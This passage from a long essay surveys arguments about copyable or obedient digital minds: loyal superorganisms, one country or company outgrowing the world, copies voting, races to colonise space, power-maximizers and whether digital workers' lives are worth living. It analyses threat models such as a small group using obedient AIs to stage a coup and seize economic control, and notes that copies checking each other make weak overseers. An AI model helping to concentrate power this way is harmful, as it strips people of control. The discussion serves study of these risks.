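Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that loyalty on this scale would be harder to achieve than Shulman thought. Evolution and human organisations have both produced a lot of loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Even people who agree completely about what they want can coordinate badly. Hanson thought uploads could get most of the gains through property rights, contracts and trade. An upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself, which would require much less of the upload than devotion to a superorganism. He expected organisations of uploads to be somewhat larger than today's, but far smaller than a civilisation.

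Much of Hanson's case concerns the difficulty of keeping everyone's aims the same, which the assumption of obedient AIs removes. But he also pointed out that even copies with the same aims learn different things if they spend years on different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge that knowledge into one mind. A superorganism that keeps going back to a single saved version would lose much of it, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Dai thought this would be less of a problem for AIs than for uploads, since a copy of an AI could probably specialise without changing its aims.

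Identical workers also make identical mistakes. Suppose a hundred different clerks each have a 1 per cent chance of falling for a new kind of fraud. On average, one of them will. If the clerks are copies in the same situation, there is a 99 per cent chance that the fraud fools none of them and a 1 per cent chance that it fools them all. Copies are also less reliable at checking each other's work. If two people each miss 5 per cent of errors, and their oversights are unrelated, both will miss only one error in 400. A copy checking another copy's work may miss exactly what the first one missed.

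Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that an attacker with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it until he found a psychological weakness, then use that weakness against every other copy. Someone who owned many digital minds could protect himself by running several different models, but they would share work less easily than identical copies.

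A company that has absorbed its rivals also has nobody to compare itself with. Shah made this point about Hanson's proposal that a huge firm could let its divisions operate like separate companies. Dai answered that the owner could still close a division that lost money, but agreed it might be hard to tell how much the rest of the company depended on it. This would be hardest if each division were the only supplier of what it made.

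### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Dai suggested that some countries would put their whole economy under one AGI, which might answer to a supreme leader, and that other countries would have to follow or fall behind. Shah doubted that countries face much pressure of this kind, because an inefficient country usually survives, while a company that loses money closes. He added that voters may care about things other than efficiency. Dai replied that an inefficient country would still lose bargaining power and its share of resources. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but admitted that this example was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory.

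Shulman thought war would strengthen the pressure. He imagined a country that could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could regard it as routine because it could replace its members using the hardware it captured. The leader of a country defended by obedient copies might reason the same way if he were safe himself and did not care what happened to his human citizens.

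Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could come to dominate without fighting. The essay assumes that AI makes growth *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, because output pays for more AI workers and they produce more output. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much, as the essay acknowledges. Its illustration uses the equation

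Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units of output and grows at 10 per cent a year, so a bloc with 40 units initially grows at about 6.7 per cent.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
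|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger bloc infinite output in year ten, so it can describe growth only until some physical limit is reached. Forethought also explains the effect in terms of time. If one country's output is 50 per cent higher than another's and both grow at 3 per cent, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later pass through the same stages of growth, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other's. On Forethought's argument, growth must become about that fast for the leader to end up with nearly everything, and its author finds much faster doubling plausible.

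This weakens Christiano's argument that a group can copy its rival's strategy, because both blocs in the table reinvest in the same way and the smaller one still falls behind. If ninety owners with 1 per cent of output each grew separately, they would all lose ground to one owner with 10 per cent.

They could avoid this by trading with each other, since the output of the whole trading bloc would then determine its growth. A leading country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

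The leader would also have to keep its technology to itself, which Forethought considers the hardest part. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so an AI might teach a German firm to build robots. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block sales that made its own country richer.

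Obedience could make such a policy possible. Forethought imagines a small group staging a coup and using obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy. The group could then refuse any trade that helped other countries catch up. Companies might also tell their AIs not to help foreign customers copy their technology, and the AIs would comply.

A coalition that outgrew everyone else might not last. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, only two people would be left after seven rounds. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought suggests that people might join anyway, because a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, its members might use AI to make promises they could not break, or a single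 country's government could forbid a breakaway.

A company could try this too, with less trouble from leaks because its managers can coordinate more closely than a country can. In Forethought's example, the company has a monopoly on the best AI for a limited time and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake that in nine months, when it would reach $512 trillion. The author expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible after AI had rapidly improved its own software. He thought a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

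If one owner did outgrow everyone else, competition would no longer push up the number of copies. In the earlier market, a sole owner would earn the most by hiring out 625 copies, but 400 would earn her 96 per cent as much. She might still choose to fill the world with digital minds. The race to become the sole owner would be fiercer than the rivalry between Ruth and Karl, because an early lead could become permanent and a contender who paused to build clinics might never catch up.

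Shulman described another way to reach a single power at the top, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Rival states could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors, with copies loyal to each side. Regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state would keep them from using what they learned to attack the country they had inspected. Shulman thought competing superorganisms would have good reason to try this, since competition might otherwise force them to adopt any change to their minds that made them more productive, even a risky one.

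### One copy, one vote

Each extra copy in a market lowers what the others can earn, but an owner who controls more than half the votes decides everything put to a vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if digital minds count as much as people, ordinary democratic principles would give control to the most numerous group. That group could set taxes, welfare payments and property rules.

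Suppose Ruth's town has 10,000 human voters and gives a vote to every resident digital mind. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, Karl can run 10,001 of them on polling day for about $240,000. Obedient copies would vote for Karl's interests, whereas independent minds would at least vote for their own. With their votes, Karl could abolish the tax that pays for the clinic and recover his money.

A copy would have a vote only if the town recognised it as a person, so Karl would have a reason to make his workers seem like people. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

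Welfare payments raise the same problem. Bostrom predicted that a guaranteed income with unlimited copying would lead to bankruptcy, and this could happen quickly. Suppose a country that produces $1 trillion a year has a million digital minds and guarantees each of them $1,000 a year. This costs $1 billion, or 0.1 per cent of output. If the number of minds doubles every month and the economy doubles every year, which would be far faster than economies normally grow, the payments exceed the country's entire output within eleven months. If the economy doubled every two months, this would take about twenty months.

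The government could set a fixed budget and divide it equally. Suppose it divides $100 billion a year among 10 million people, who get $10,000 each, and a copy costs $50 a year to run. Making another copy is profitable as long as the payment is above $50, and obedient copies would presumably hand whatever they didn't need to their owner. The payment would fall to $50 once there were two billion recipients, and a human could not live on that. Dividing the money by need would not help the humans, because the same sum does far more for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could keep one person alive for a month or ten digital minds for a year.

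They test a possible reply by asking whether people would accept it for themselves if they could reproduce as easily. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes, and think human societies would restrict its use.

One rule that passes this test would make anyone who copies himself share his vote with the copies, so that copying brings no extra political power. But the copies would live different lives and might come to disagree with him and with each other. If he made 9,999 of them, each would have only a ten-thousandth of a human neighbour's vote. The rule also has to cover Karl, whose workers are not copies of him. If all the minds he orders must share his one vote, he can control it by telling them what to do. If they have votes of their own, he has a reason to order more.

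Before creating a new mind, parents could also have to post a bond large enough to support it. At a 5 per cent return, a $20,000 bond would provide $1,000 a year for ever. The welfare system would survive, but people would lose some of their freedom to reproduce, and Karl could still afford far more copies than Ruth could. Permits issued by quota would avoid favouring the rich but would leave officials to decide who may have descendants. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of copies that someone made illegally. This would remove the incentive to make them, but it would penalise the copies for something they did not do.

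Humans could instead keep votes and benefits for themselves. States already treat citizens better than foreigners, and some philosophers think communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing others. They add that an AI that has been someone's assistant for years may belong to her community more than a stranger on the other side of the world does.

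A deal between humans and digital minds might satisfy nearly everyone if there is enough wealth to share. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that turn them into welfare very efficiently, and 0.01 per cent to humans. Someone who wanted the greatest total welfare would lose almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might also find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. But humans would be giving up control, and would need some assurance that the digital minds, who would vastly outnumber them, would keep honouring the deal.

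To provide it, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design later generations. Some people object to choosing a mind's preferences before it exists, as they would object to engineering a child to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom answer that anyone building a digital mind has to give it some preferences, and that a careful builder might avoid the inner conflict such engineering could cause in a human. With many rival owners, however, whoever orders the minds chooses their preferences. Karl would order minds that support him, and the arrangement would last only if the minds who wanted to preserve it remained a majority.

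## The race for unclaimed resources in space

A town can refuse to give Karl's copies the vote and a state can tax them, but neither could do much about a ship that Karl sent to another star a century ago. If nobody there can enforce a claim, whoever arrives first will own what they find, and speed will matter more than saving resources.

Distance also limits what reinvestment can achieve. No ship can travel faster than light, so if settlers spread out in every direction at a steady speed, the volume of their territory grows with the cube of time, while the number of copies can grow exponentially. Suppose that in year 1,000 the settled region has exactly enough energy and material for the copies living in it, and that the copies would double every thousand years if nothing stopped them. That is far slower than in Hanson's growth model, where the number of workers doubled about every ten months,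 but the copies would still eventually need more than the region could supply.

| Year | Territory | Copies, if nothing stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 125 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 12,000 | 1,728 | 2,048 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 524,288 |

The copies outgrow the territory before year 12,000, or within the first decade if they double every ten years. From then on, unless technology improves, the economy can grow only as fast as its territory, which in year 10,000 means about 0.03 per cent a year. Karl would gain little by reinvesting 90 per cent of his returns, because there would be almost nothing new to invest in. He could still gain by reaching new stars before Ruth. If his ships travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light and hers at 49.5 per cent, she reaches a star 100 light-years away two years after he has settled it.

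### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson observed in *The Great Filter* that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) later turned this into a model. Space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" is a ship that carries what is needed to start a colony. It lands at an oasis, where the colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Faster seeds take more resources, and so do tougher ones, which are more likely to survive collisions with dust and cosmic rays. The first seed to land at an oasis owns it, and Hanson ignores the resources needed to defend it afterwards.

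Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stars worth settling are 50 light-years apart, ships travel at half the speed of light, and one ship in a hundred survives the trip. A patient lineage spends 100 years at each star, builds 1,000 ships and founds ten new colonies. An impatient lineage leaves after 60 years with 100 ships and founds one. The patient lineage has far more colonies, but it takes 200 years to advance 50 light-years, while the impatient one takes 160. After 10,000 years the impatient lineage is 3,125 light-years from home and the patient one 2,500, so the stars the patient lineage would settle next already have owners.

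Hanson's first result generalises this. At the leading edge, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another. If two survived, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther and still have one seed survive, and their descendants would become the new leading edge. So the race uses up everything a colony could have saved. In Hanson's example, one ship in a trillion survives the journey. If ships were twice as hard to destroy, one in a million would survive, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on building each one.

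The race may not start right away. Hanson finds that if ships are lost at a constant rate per light-year, the leading colonists launch nothing until growth at home has begun to slow. In that case, Karl would fill the solar system with his fleet before trying to leave it.

The most important result for the number of digital minds is that few colonists remain in any region long after the frontier has passed, and the space behind the frontier eventually makes up nearly all the settled volume. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they rush to catch up. They take only the resources that support fast growth and leave those that yield returns slowly, such as most of a star's light. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. A race for speed could thus leave most of space nearly empty rather than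 filled with copies.

Hanson offered this partly to explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. We would expect the same result if nobody had ever settled space.

Slower settlers could arrive later and live on the trunks. If they left from the same place at the same time, at 79 per cent of the leaders' speed, they would have covered about half the leaders' volume at any given moment, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. Hanson admits that leaving out such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the paper. Joining a later wave is also Ruth's best chance in his model, if Karl's stragglers let her land.

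An agreement to go slower would be hard to enforce. In a March 1998 email discussion, Hanson told Wei Dai that colonisation without property rights happens at the fastest possible speed, so any effective rule would slow it down. Anyone who slipped ahead of the wave would be very hard to catch, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought other colonists in the same area could do the enforcing. He also suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to know.

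### Races that an agreement could stop

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates negative-sum races from another problem that he thinks people too often confuse with them. In a negative-sum race, every party ends up worse off than under some available alternative. His example is Hanson's race, in which everyone uses up resources to go faster and would have preferred to go slower. The solution is an agreement that the parties can trust each other to keep. He admits that this is hard to do, but he hopes better technology will help and points out that nobody in such a race wants the waste.

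A *power-maximizer* values growth and the use of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith first called such agents "locusts", but later regretted the word because it made them sound like pests. His example is a settler who arrives in a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to reach the next one about 1 per cent sooner. Someone who wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would think this was mad, and would gladly agree with rivals to stop. The power-maximizer has no reason to agree, and Carlsmith compares cooperating with one to cooperating with a leopard.

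Hanson's settlers might all prefer to go slower at first and race only because they fail to coordinate. After enough generations, though, the frontier would consist of lineages that like going fast. An agreement that everyone would have signed in the first century might have no supporters ten thousand years later. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

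### What it costs Ruth to keep up

Suppose Ruth and Karl each own half of a galaxy, and the galaxy next door is unclaimed. Each can burn some of what they own to send more and faster ships, and each gets a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what they burned.

If both want galaxies to do something with them, each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy, half of what they have. They split the new galaxy equally, and each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed not to race, each would have had a whole one.

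Now suppose that Karl cares only about taking new territory, and burns everything he has. Ruth's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy. She keeps 0.29, wins 0.29 of the new galaxy and ends up with about 0.59. Karl wins the other 0.71 of the new galaxy. If Ruth had matched him by burning her entire half, she would have won half of the new galaxy and had nothing else.

Christiano's assumption that people can match any rival's strategy can fail in this way when the rival is a power-maximizer. Ruth is free to copy Karl and knows exactly how, but she would have to give up something she wants, while he gives up nothing he wants. Because she holds back, she enters the next race with about 45 per cent of what they own between them, although they began as equals.

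Carlsmith's claim that nobody can bargain with such a rival seems too strong for this Karl. Ruth could offer him three quarters of the new galaxy if neither of them burned anything. He would get 0.75 of the new galaxy instead of 0.71, and she would end up with 0.75 galaxies in total instead of 0.59. But Karl would also keep his old half, so he would own 1.25 galaxies to her 0.75. He gets these terms because, unlike hers, his threat to burn everything is believable. Such an agreement would preserve the resources but not her share of them. If Karl enjoyed the burning itself, even this offer would fail.

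### How much speed can an owner buy?

The example assumes that an owner who burns twice as much can claim much more territory, which physics may not allow. A ship travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light has about three and a half times as much kinetic energy as the same ship at 99 per cent, but goes less than 1 per cent faster. Even at the higher speed, a one-tonne ship has only about as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in five millionths of a second. Launching and stopping it would take a good deal more, especially if it had to carry its own fuel for braking. Even so, Ruth could probably send ships close to the highest useful speed and keep almost all of her galaxy.

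Karl could instead send more ships than she does, or send warships to escort them. Whether this would help him depends partly on how far a ship can go in one trip. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range colonisation, which involves few generations and might therefore lead to different strategies. The paper's starting point is close to an argument by the researchers Armstrong and Sandberg, summarised in the forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy that anyone can reach. If so, there might be only one round of launches, and ownership would depend mostly on who could launch first. Someone could be first through luck or by having grown fastest at home, without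 any preference for burning resources.

Optimists about the race add that Ruth's intentions would barely slow her probes. The probes already need a guidance system and a huge library of technical knowledge, and a few more pages telling them to build hospitals when they have finished expanding would slow them by perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind Karl's. Even so small an advantage would win an endless race, but this race must end because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. Ruth's probes could therefore stop burning resources and start building before the final stage.

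Ruth's probes also have to keep following her intentions throughout the trip. Engineers can store redundant copies of an instruction and correct errors far more reliably than genes do. Changing the instructions after launch is harder. If Ruth sends a probe at 90 per cent of the speed of light and radios new orders a hundred years later, the orders reach it a thousand years after launch. An intent-aligned AI is supposed to find out what its principal wants, but this one would have to wait many lifetimes for each answer. Ruth can order her probes to obey later messages, but Karl doesn't need to send any if his only order is to keep going.

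### Who would want to burn a galaxy?

Few people, if any, value growth for its own sake enough to use up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even Karl spends a tenth of his income. The rich rivals who compete to own the most come closer, but someone who wants to be the richest person alive might not care about being first to a galaxy that nobody he knows will ever see.

When an audience member remarked that the world has no full power-maximizers yet, only the possibility of partial ones, Carlsmith answered that competition would still push in that direction. Someone who first wants money or territory for other purposes may compete better after coming to value it in itself. He mentioned the writer Nick Land's view that capitalism is already heading towards power for its own sake. The process Carlsmith describes seems to be a gradual drift, which would need more time and more rounds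 of competition than a single round of launches would provide.

Obedient AIs could act as if someone held a power-maximizer's values, even when nobody does. Karl's standing order to his fleet to keep expanding would outlive him, even if he gave it only to make his grandchildren rich, and after his death nobody could persuade him to reconsider. It seems easier to give such an order carelessly than to become the kind of person who really means it.

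### Holding on to a galaxy

The easier it is to defend territory against latecomers, the more it matters to arrive first. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) considers a war between two galaxies about 2.5 million light-years apart, each with mature technology and able to use all its stars. Millidge is an AI researcher and says he is not a physicist.

Lasers would be the attacker's fastest weapon. Lasers powered by stars across a galaxy could destroy a planet without warning if they all fired at one spot. (On Millidge's figures, vaporising the Earth would take about a thousandth of a second, a hundred times longer than he states.) But the attacker would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict a star's position over those five million years well enough to hit it,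 but not the position of a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

An attacker could also throw solid objects at close to the speed of light. These can steer towards a target as they approach, but the defender would have warning, because an object travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive roughly 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could then make it miss with a small push from a laser, which would take far less energy than the launch. Invasion fleets would be the worst option, because they have to carry fuel for slowing down and their braking would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could hope to gain.

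An unsigned online critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, rates Millidge's conclusion as probably right, but objects that a galaxy-wide laser array could not synchronise itself during a battle, since no signal travels faster than light. The defence Millidge describes also requires the defender to move most of its industry away from stars and scatter it among billions of moving habitats, which he accepts is less efficient.

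He makes an exception for attackers who hate their target and do not care how much they lose in the war. Carlsmith's power-maximizers fit this exception only partly. One that wants to grow would avoid a war that shrank it, just as a paperclip maker would. But Carlsmith also imagines one that likes building and using weapons, and it might attack anyway. Its neighbours would have to arm themselves and could not end the arms race by negotiating.

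Defense is also easiest in wars between distant galaxies. A missile aimed at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives people there time to move, but in Earth orbit everything is close together, so people would have much less time. If Ruth and Karl competed for the solar system first, they would be doing so where Millidge's argument is weakest.

If defence does win, arriving first matters more. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, discussing Millidge's essay, infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Ruth could not take a galaxy that someone else had already settled. Ownership of most of the universe would then depend on a race lasting a few million years, which is brief compared with the age of the stars.

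Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are sure space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that it does at perhaps 80 per cent, and reckoned that letting power-maximizers run free would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average, because they would take more or less everything in the other 20 per cent of cases. The commenter argued that whoever reached resources first could defend them with a small fraction of them, but acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be too big to dodge attacks.

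The 20 per cent covers only what attackers would take. The same commenter named two other dangers that seemed comparable in size. One was a hurried launch that left cautious owners behind, which a strong defence would not prevent. The other was vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that somebody could cause this deliberately, in which case an owner with very little could destroy what everyone else had.

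### Meeting expansionists from elsewhere

Even if people agreed to go slowly and kept power-maximizers from gaining ground, they might meet an alien civilisation that had done neither. When an audience member asked Carlsmith whether this meant the careful civilisation was doomed, he conceded that it would lose to fully grown power-maximizers from elsewhere or end up in a wasteful arms race with them, because nobody had prevented that competition where it started.

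He doubted that the meeting would ever happen. People seemed to him far too sure that aliens exist, often because of a paper about "grabby aliens", meaning civilisations that expand and visibly change the space they take. He thought the simplest explanation for our not seeing any was that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely big. He called his own reasoning unsophisticated next to the paper's and said he could be wrong.

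If defenders have the advantage in conflicts between galaxies, a civilisation that expanded slowly could still keep what it had settled, though it would have settled less than a faster one. It would be in most danger before it began to spread. Wiblin notes that humanity lives on one planet whose orbit can be predicted far into the future, making it an ideal target for a distant laser. He takes some comfort from the fact that nobody has fired one at Earth in the past billion years.

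## Bostrom's two futures: would the new populations have lives worth living?

If Karl does end up with most of the galaxy and fills it with digital workers, how bad that is depends on what their lives are like, if they have lives at all. Bostrom addresses this question in his 2004 paper on human evolution, where he argues against the optimistic belief that evolution tends towards better things because it has so far led from unconscious microbes to language, reason and longer lives.

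Bostrom thinks this record is weak evidence. If life died out on 999 of every thousand planets where it started, before intelligent beings evolved, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, just as we do. And even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, it happened among creatures that could not copy or edit their minds. Bostrom describes two ways things could go wrong once minds can be copied and edited. He does not predict either, but thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out.

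### Hiring out the mind

In the first scenario, researchers gradually learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that handle, say, arithmetic or language, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload who has accounts to do rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping up her own skills. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and then an executive module that scans her goals and manages her assets to suit them. Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, but they are less efficient and so lose out over time.

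The final result could be an economy of modules with no minds in it, even if nobody wants that. Bostrom compares the modules to things we already treat as having no welfare of their own. A multinational company is very complicated, but most people assume it feels nothing and have no qualms about closing it if it serves nobody. A surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. A society made up only of such things, which Bostrom calls "uninhabited", could be rich and technologically advanced with nobody there to benefit. He does not object to machines replacing humans as such, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

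The scenario assumes that separate modules would be more efficient than whole minds. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to match it, and that both might need a matching executive module. In that case, the most efficient unit would be about the size of a human mind. But human brains cannot swap parts or exchange signals at high speed, so our kind of mind may be the best design only under limits that software does not have.

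Bostrom's executive module closely resembles an intent-aligned AI, since it finds out what its principal wants and manages her property accordingly. Karl already has one. While he is alive, his economy is inhabited even if none of his workers feels anything, because he enjoys the proceeds. It could become uninhabited after his death if his AIs kept obeying his standing order to reinvest.

### Could competition remove consciousness?

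In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith suggested that fierce competition might leave only as much consciousness as work requires, just as a very demanding employer gives staff only as much time off as they need to keep working. But he left open whether consciousness could be removed, since perhaps any agent that can examine its own states and has a model of itself and the world is conscious to some degree. If so, even a world of power-maximizers would contain a lot of consciousness, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other. He was more doubtful that such a world would have much pleasure, beauty or love. He noted that people often cooperate because it benefits them, but that they are not always nice to the weak.

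A commenter on Caplan's Econlib list of complaints thought it almost ridiculous that engineers could emulate a whole brain without knowing how to suppress its self-awareness. If they kept only the intellect, the commenter argued, nobody would have to motivate uploads or fear them. Hanson replied that we know of no self-awareness part that someone could remove without breaking the rest. The commenter accepted this but expected brain science to be much further along by the time anyone could emulate a brain.

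Hanson dismisses the view that machines cannot be conscious. In another exchange on Econlib, he told a critic that this view amounted to caring only about creatures made of atoms with eight protons (oxygen), and called it "a bizarrely numerological moral theory".

Even if Carlsmith's suggestion is right, Bostrom's first scenario could still happen. An arithmetic module doesn't need a model of itself. If only the executive modules had one, and each directed a thousand others, only one module in 1,001 would be conscious.

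### Work without end

In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers are conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. He thinks much of the meaning of human life comes from things like humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy and friendship. We enjoy these because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In future, the most successful workers might be those who work nonstop to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

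Hanson expected uploads to keep whatever rest made them more productive, which suggests a limit to the drudgery. But copying could greatly reduce the rest needed. Suppose a worker needs a good night's sleep before an eight-hour shift. Using the method Shulman described, her owner could save her state when she wakes and start a million copies from it. Each copy would work one shift and stop. The owner would get eight million hours of well-rested work from one night's sleep, and almost all the experience in this workforce would be of work.

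That might not be so bad if the workers enjoyed it. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to a section of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, summarises his reasons for being unsure whether they would. Employers would select people who like working, and software workers would not suffer injuries. But many people dislike their jobs, and it is unclear whether happiness would make a mind work harder. If it did, owners would have a commercial reason to provide it.

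### Many poor copies or one rich one

Hanson thinks the uploads would not regard their poverty as bad. A lineage that copies itself many times has less wealth per member, but he takes its choice as a sign that it prefers many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compares the lineage to parents who take on the expense of children when they could have had a rich life of leisure.

In the discussion below the reading guide, Hanson also objected to comparing poor uploads with slaves, saying that most people who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves. Uploads might have to work long hours to survive, he said, but they need never be hungry, cold or sick, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another commenter thought that uploads who cared about luxury would lose out to those who cared only about their work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings could not be too distracting,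 but thought they could still be luxurious. It is less clear how much he thinks such lives are worth, though according to a reader on Overcoming Bias, he values a workaholic's life at least half as much as other lives.

Caplan doubted that the uploads would be so comfortable. If hunger and pain are optional for software, he asked, why wouldn't its creators threaten to inflict them, and carry out the threats to make them credible? Hanson argues in his book that pain probably does not motivate skilled workers well, since employers in modern industry hardly ever use it. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

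An obedient AI cannot quit, but its owner has no need to threaten it because it is already trying to do what he wants. Its obedience removes one motive for cruelty, but also Hanson's best evidence that the copies' lives would be good. The contract lawyer in his example knows what living on a low wage is like, so her agreement to make a copy of herself suggests that such a life is worth living. A company can copy its legal AI without asking it, and even if asked, an AI trained to be helpful might well say yes whatever its life was like.

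Even among uploads, the evidence that lives would be worth living is not very strong. Competition selects people who are willing to live on little, whether they enjoy a hard life or merely put up with it.

Hanson asks people who find such a future repellent to first consider it from its typical inhabitants' point of view. In a passage the reading guide reprints, he notes that foragers often strongly criticised farmers, as farmers did industry. He compares rejecting our distant descendants to disowning a child, which he says parents should do only after studying the child's life in some detail. If critics still object after doing the same, he cannot confidently say they are wrong. But his advice assumes that the inhabitants have a point of view, and in Bostrom's first scenario they might not.

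### Could play survive as a way to impress others?

Both scenarios assume that competition eliminates useless activities, yet people have always danced, joked and thrown parties, and other species put on displays too. The usual explanation is that displays requiring a lot of resources are hard to fake. A peacock in poor health cannot maintain an extravagant tail, so a peahen can learn something about his health from his tail. Future minds might also need poetry, or even consciousness, to prove their quality to each other. Bostrom does not rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it.

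Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. There might also be less wasteful ways to prove an upload's abilities. Banks already rely more on financial statements than on a customer's expensive watch, and an auditor could inspect an upload directly and certify what it can do. Finally, future displays might be beautiful, like a nightingale's song, or dull, like a toad's croak, and some displays are not worth having. At potlatches, ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

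The first two replies seem strong for workers who earn their living by being copied. They are weaker for human owners, who still fall in love and want each other's admiration. Even if an audit could prove that Karl is rich, he might still want a concert hall with his name on it. Display could therefore last as long as people own the economy, even if it disappeared among their workers. It is unclear how much of it would be worth having, since Karl might show off by having the largest fleet.

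### A shrinking share of the universe

Bostrom calls beings who keep their consciousness and their pleasures *eudaemonic agents*, from a Greek word for flourishing. He distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. They might gradually lose what they own until they die out, as an animal species does when a rival takes over its food supply. Or they might survive forever without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth steadily shrinks.

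Bostrom thinks the second outcome would still be a disaster. The beings that cared only about growth would spread, using up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Secure property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already had, and these agents might even claim some new territory, but the faster growers would eventually take the rest.

Eudaemonic agents could grow richer even as their share of total wealth shrank, as Ruth did alongside Karl. Whether this is a disaster depends on where everyone else's wealth came from. If agents who do nothing but work built factories that nobody else would have built, the eudaemonic agents have lost nothing. Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could be beneficial on balance if they increased total wealth, and suggests that robots that own property and feel nothing might do so.

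His argument is much stronger for territory. Stars already exist, so every star that Karl's fleet takes is one that eudaemonic agents could have had.

### What happiness would cost

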